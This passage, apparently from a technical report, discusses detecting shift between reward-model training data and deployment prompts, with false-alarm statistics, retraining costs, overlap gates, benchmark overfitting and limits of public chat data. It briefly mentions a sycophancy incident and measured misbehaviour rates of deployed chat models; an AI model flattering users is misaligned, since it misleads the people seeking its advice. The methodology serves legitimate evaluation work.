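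Frequent checks cause false alarms. A weekly test at the usual 5% significance level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without any drift. Keeping that yearly chance at 5% requires a significance level of about 0.1% for each weekly test, which delays the response to real changes. Small new topics barely change total variation, so they need a separate check. If legal questions make up 0.1% of prompts, a weekly sample of 2,000 has an 86% chance of containing at least one.

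Retraining after each alarm can take a lot of compute. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes periodic RLHF, in which developers collect some comparisons, train a new reward model and policy, and use the new policy to generate the next responses for comparison. Shorter periods improve the results but require more training runs, each of which starts again from the initial models and uses all the comparisons collected so far. With 1,600 batches of comparisons, a period of 400 batches requires four runs that process 4,000 batches in total, while a period of 200 requires eight runs that process 7,200. The paper proposes updating the existing models as comparisons arrive, which avoids the repeated training.

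Nie and colleagues at Meta train their reward models on a schedule, in every development cycle, and they deployed eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025. In each cycle, they also rebuild part of the chat model's training data from the latest user traffic. A schedule needs no drift threshold and has a predictable cost, but a sudden change can go unaddressed until the next cycle.

Such changes may be common. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more within one model's deployment than between successive deployments, although changes to the system prompt could explain some of this. They suggest using only the most recent conversations may improve forecasts. After the sycophancy incident, OpenAI also wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less often a year earlier. Tracking the share of such conversations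 might have prompted a sycophancy evaluation before the launch.

### Obstacles to fixed thresholds

None of these uses connects an overlap threshold to a measured amount of harm. Meta's limit comes closest, but it applies to win rates. To set an overlap threshold the same way, a developer would have to record overlap before many releases and compare it with the reward-model errors found afterwards. Releases that the gate blocked would provide no data unless the developer tested them another way.

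Choosing a radius and measuring its gain on the same benchmark can overstate the gain. Mandal and colleagues call ε = 0.2 the optimal radius on RewardBench and report the gain on the same benchmark. Only two radii, 0.1 and 0.2, matched or beat standard training over five runs. If both were equally good and each result had a standard error of 0.4 points, picking the better one would inflate the result by about 0.2 points on average, a third of the reported 0.6-point gain. The developer should choose the radius on one test set and report the gain on another. Even then, neither test set measures how far deployment prompts will shift.

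Responses keep changing during policy training, so the developer has to measure overlap on the release candidate to apply a gate. By then the developer has already paid for the training, so checking saved versions during training is a reasonable compromise.

A new embedding can change the result of a gate even when nothing else has changed. The same 10,000 comparisons would pass the two-thirds rule with an effective sample size of 6,800 at one layer of a network and fail it with 900 at another. A separate embedding model can stay fixed when the chat model changes. When the developer replaces the embedding model, they should run both the old and new versions on the same data to reset the threshold.

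Even a laboratory may not see all the prompts its models receive. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. Suppose a company has a similar policy and 20% of its prompts come from business customers. If legal questions make up 4% of business prompts and 0.25% of the rest, their true share is 1%, but the company measures 0.25%, so the quota never applies.

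Outside researchers usually have no access to production prompts. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether they could use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, instead. For recent models, the misbehaviour rates they predicted from WildChat were wrong by a factor of about three on average. The errors were about 37 times as large in the categories most closely related to agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and works through many steps, as in the other categories. WildChat can therefore help outsiders evaluate ordinary chat, but it is a poor basis for an overlap gate on an agent.

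All these rules are unstable for small groups. If 20 of 2,000 sampled prompts are legal questions, the 95% interval for their share runs from about 0.65% to 1.5%. A quota that covers groups with at least a 1% share could then apply to legal questions one month and not the next, even if their true share stayed the same. The developer can prevent this by adding a group to the quota when the upper end of its interval reaches 1%, and removing it only if the upper end stays below 0.5% for several months.
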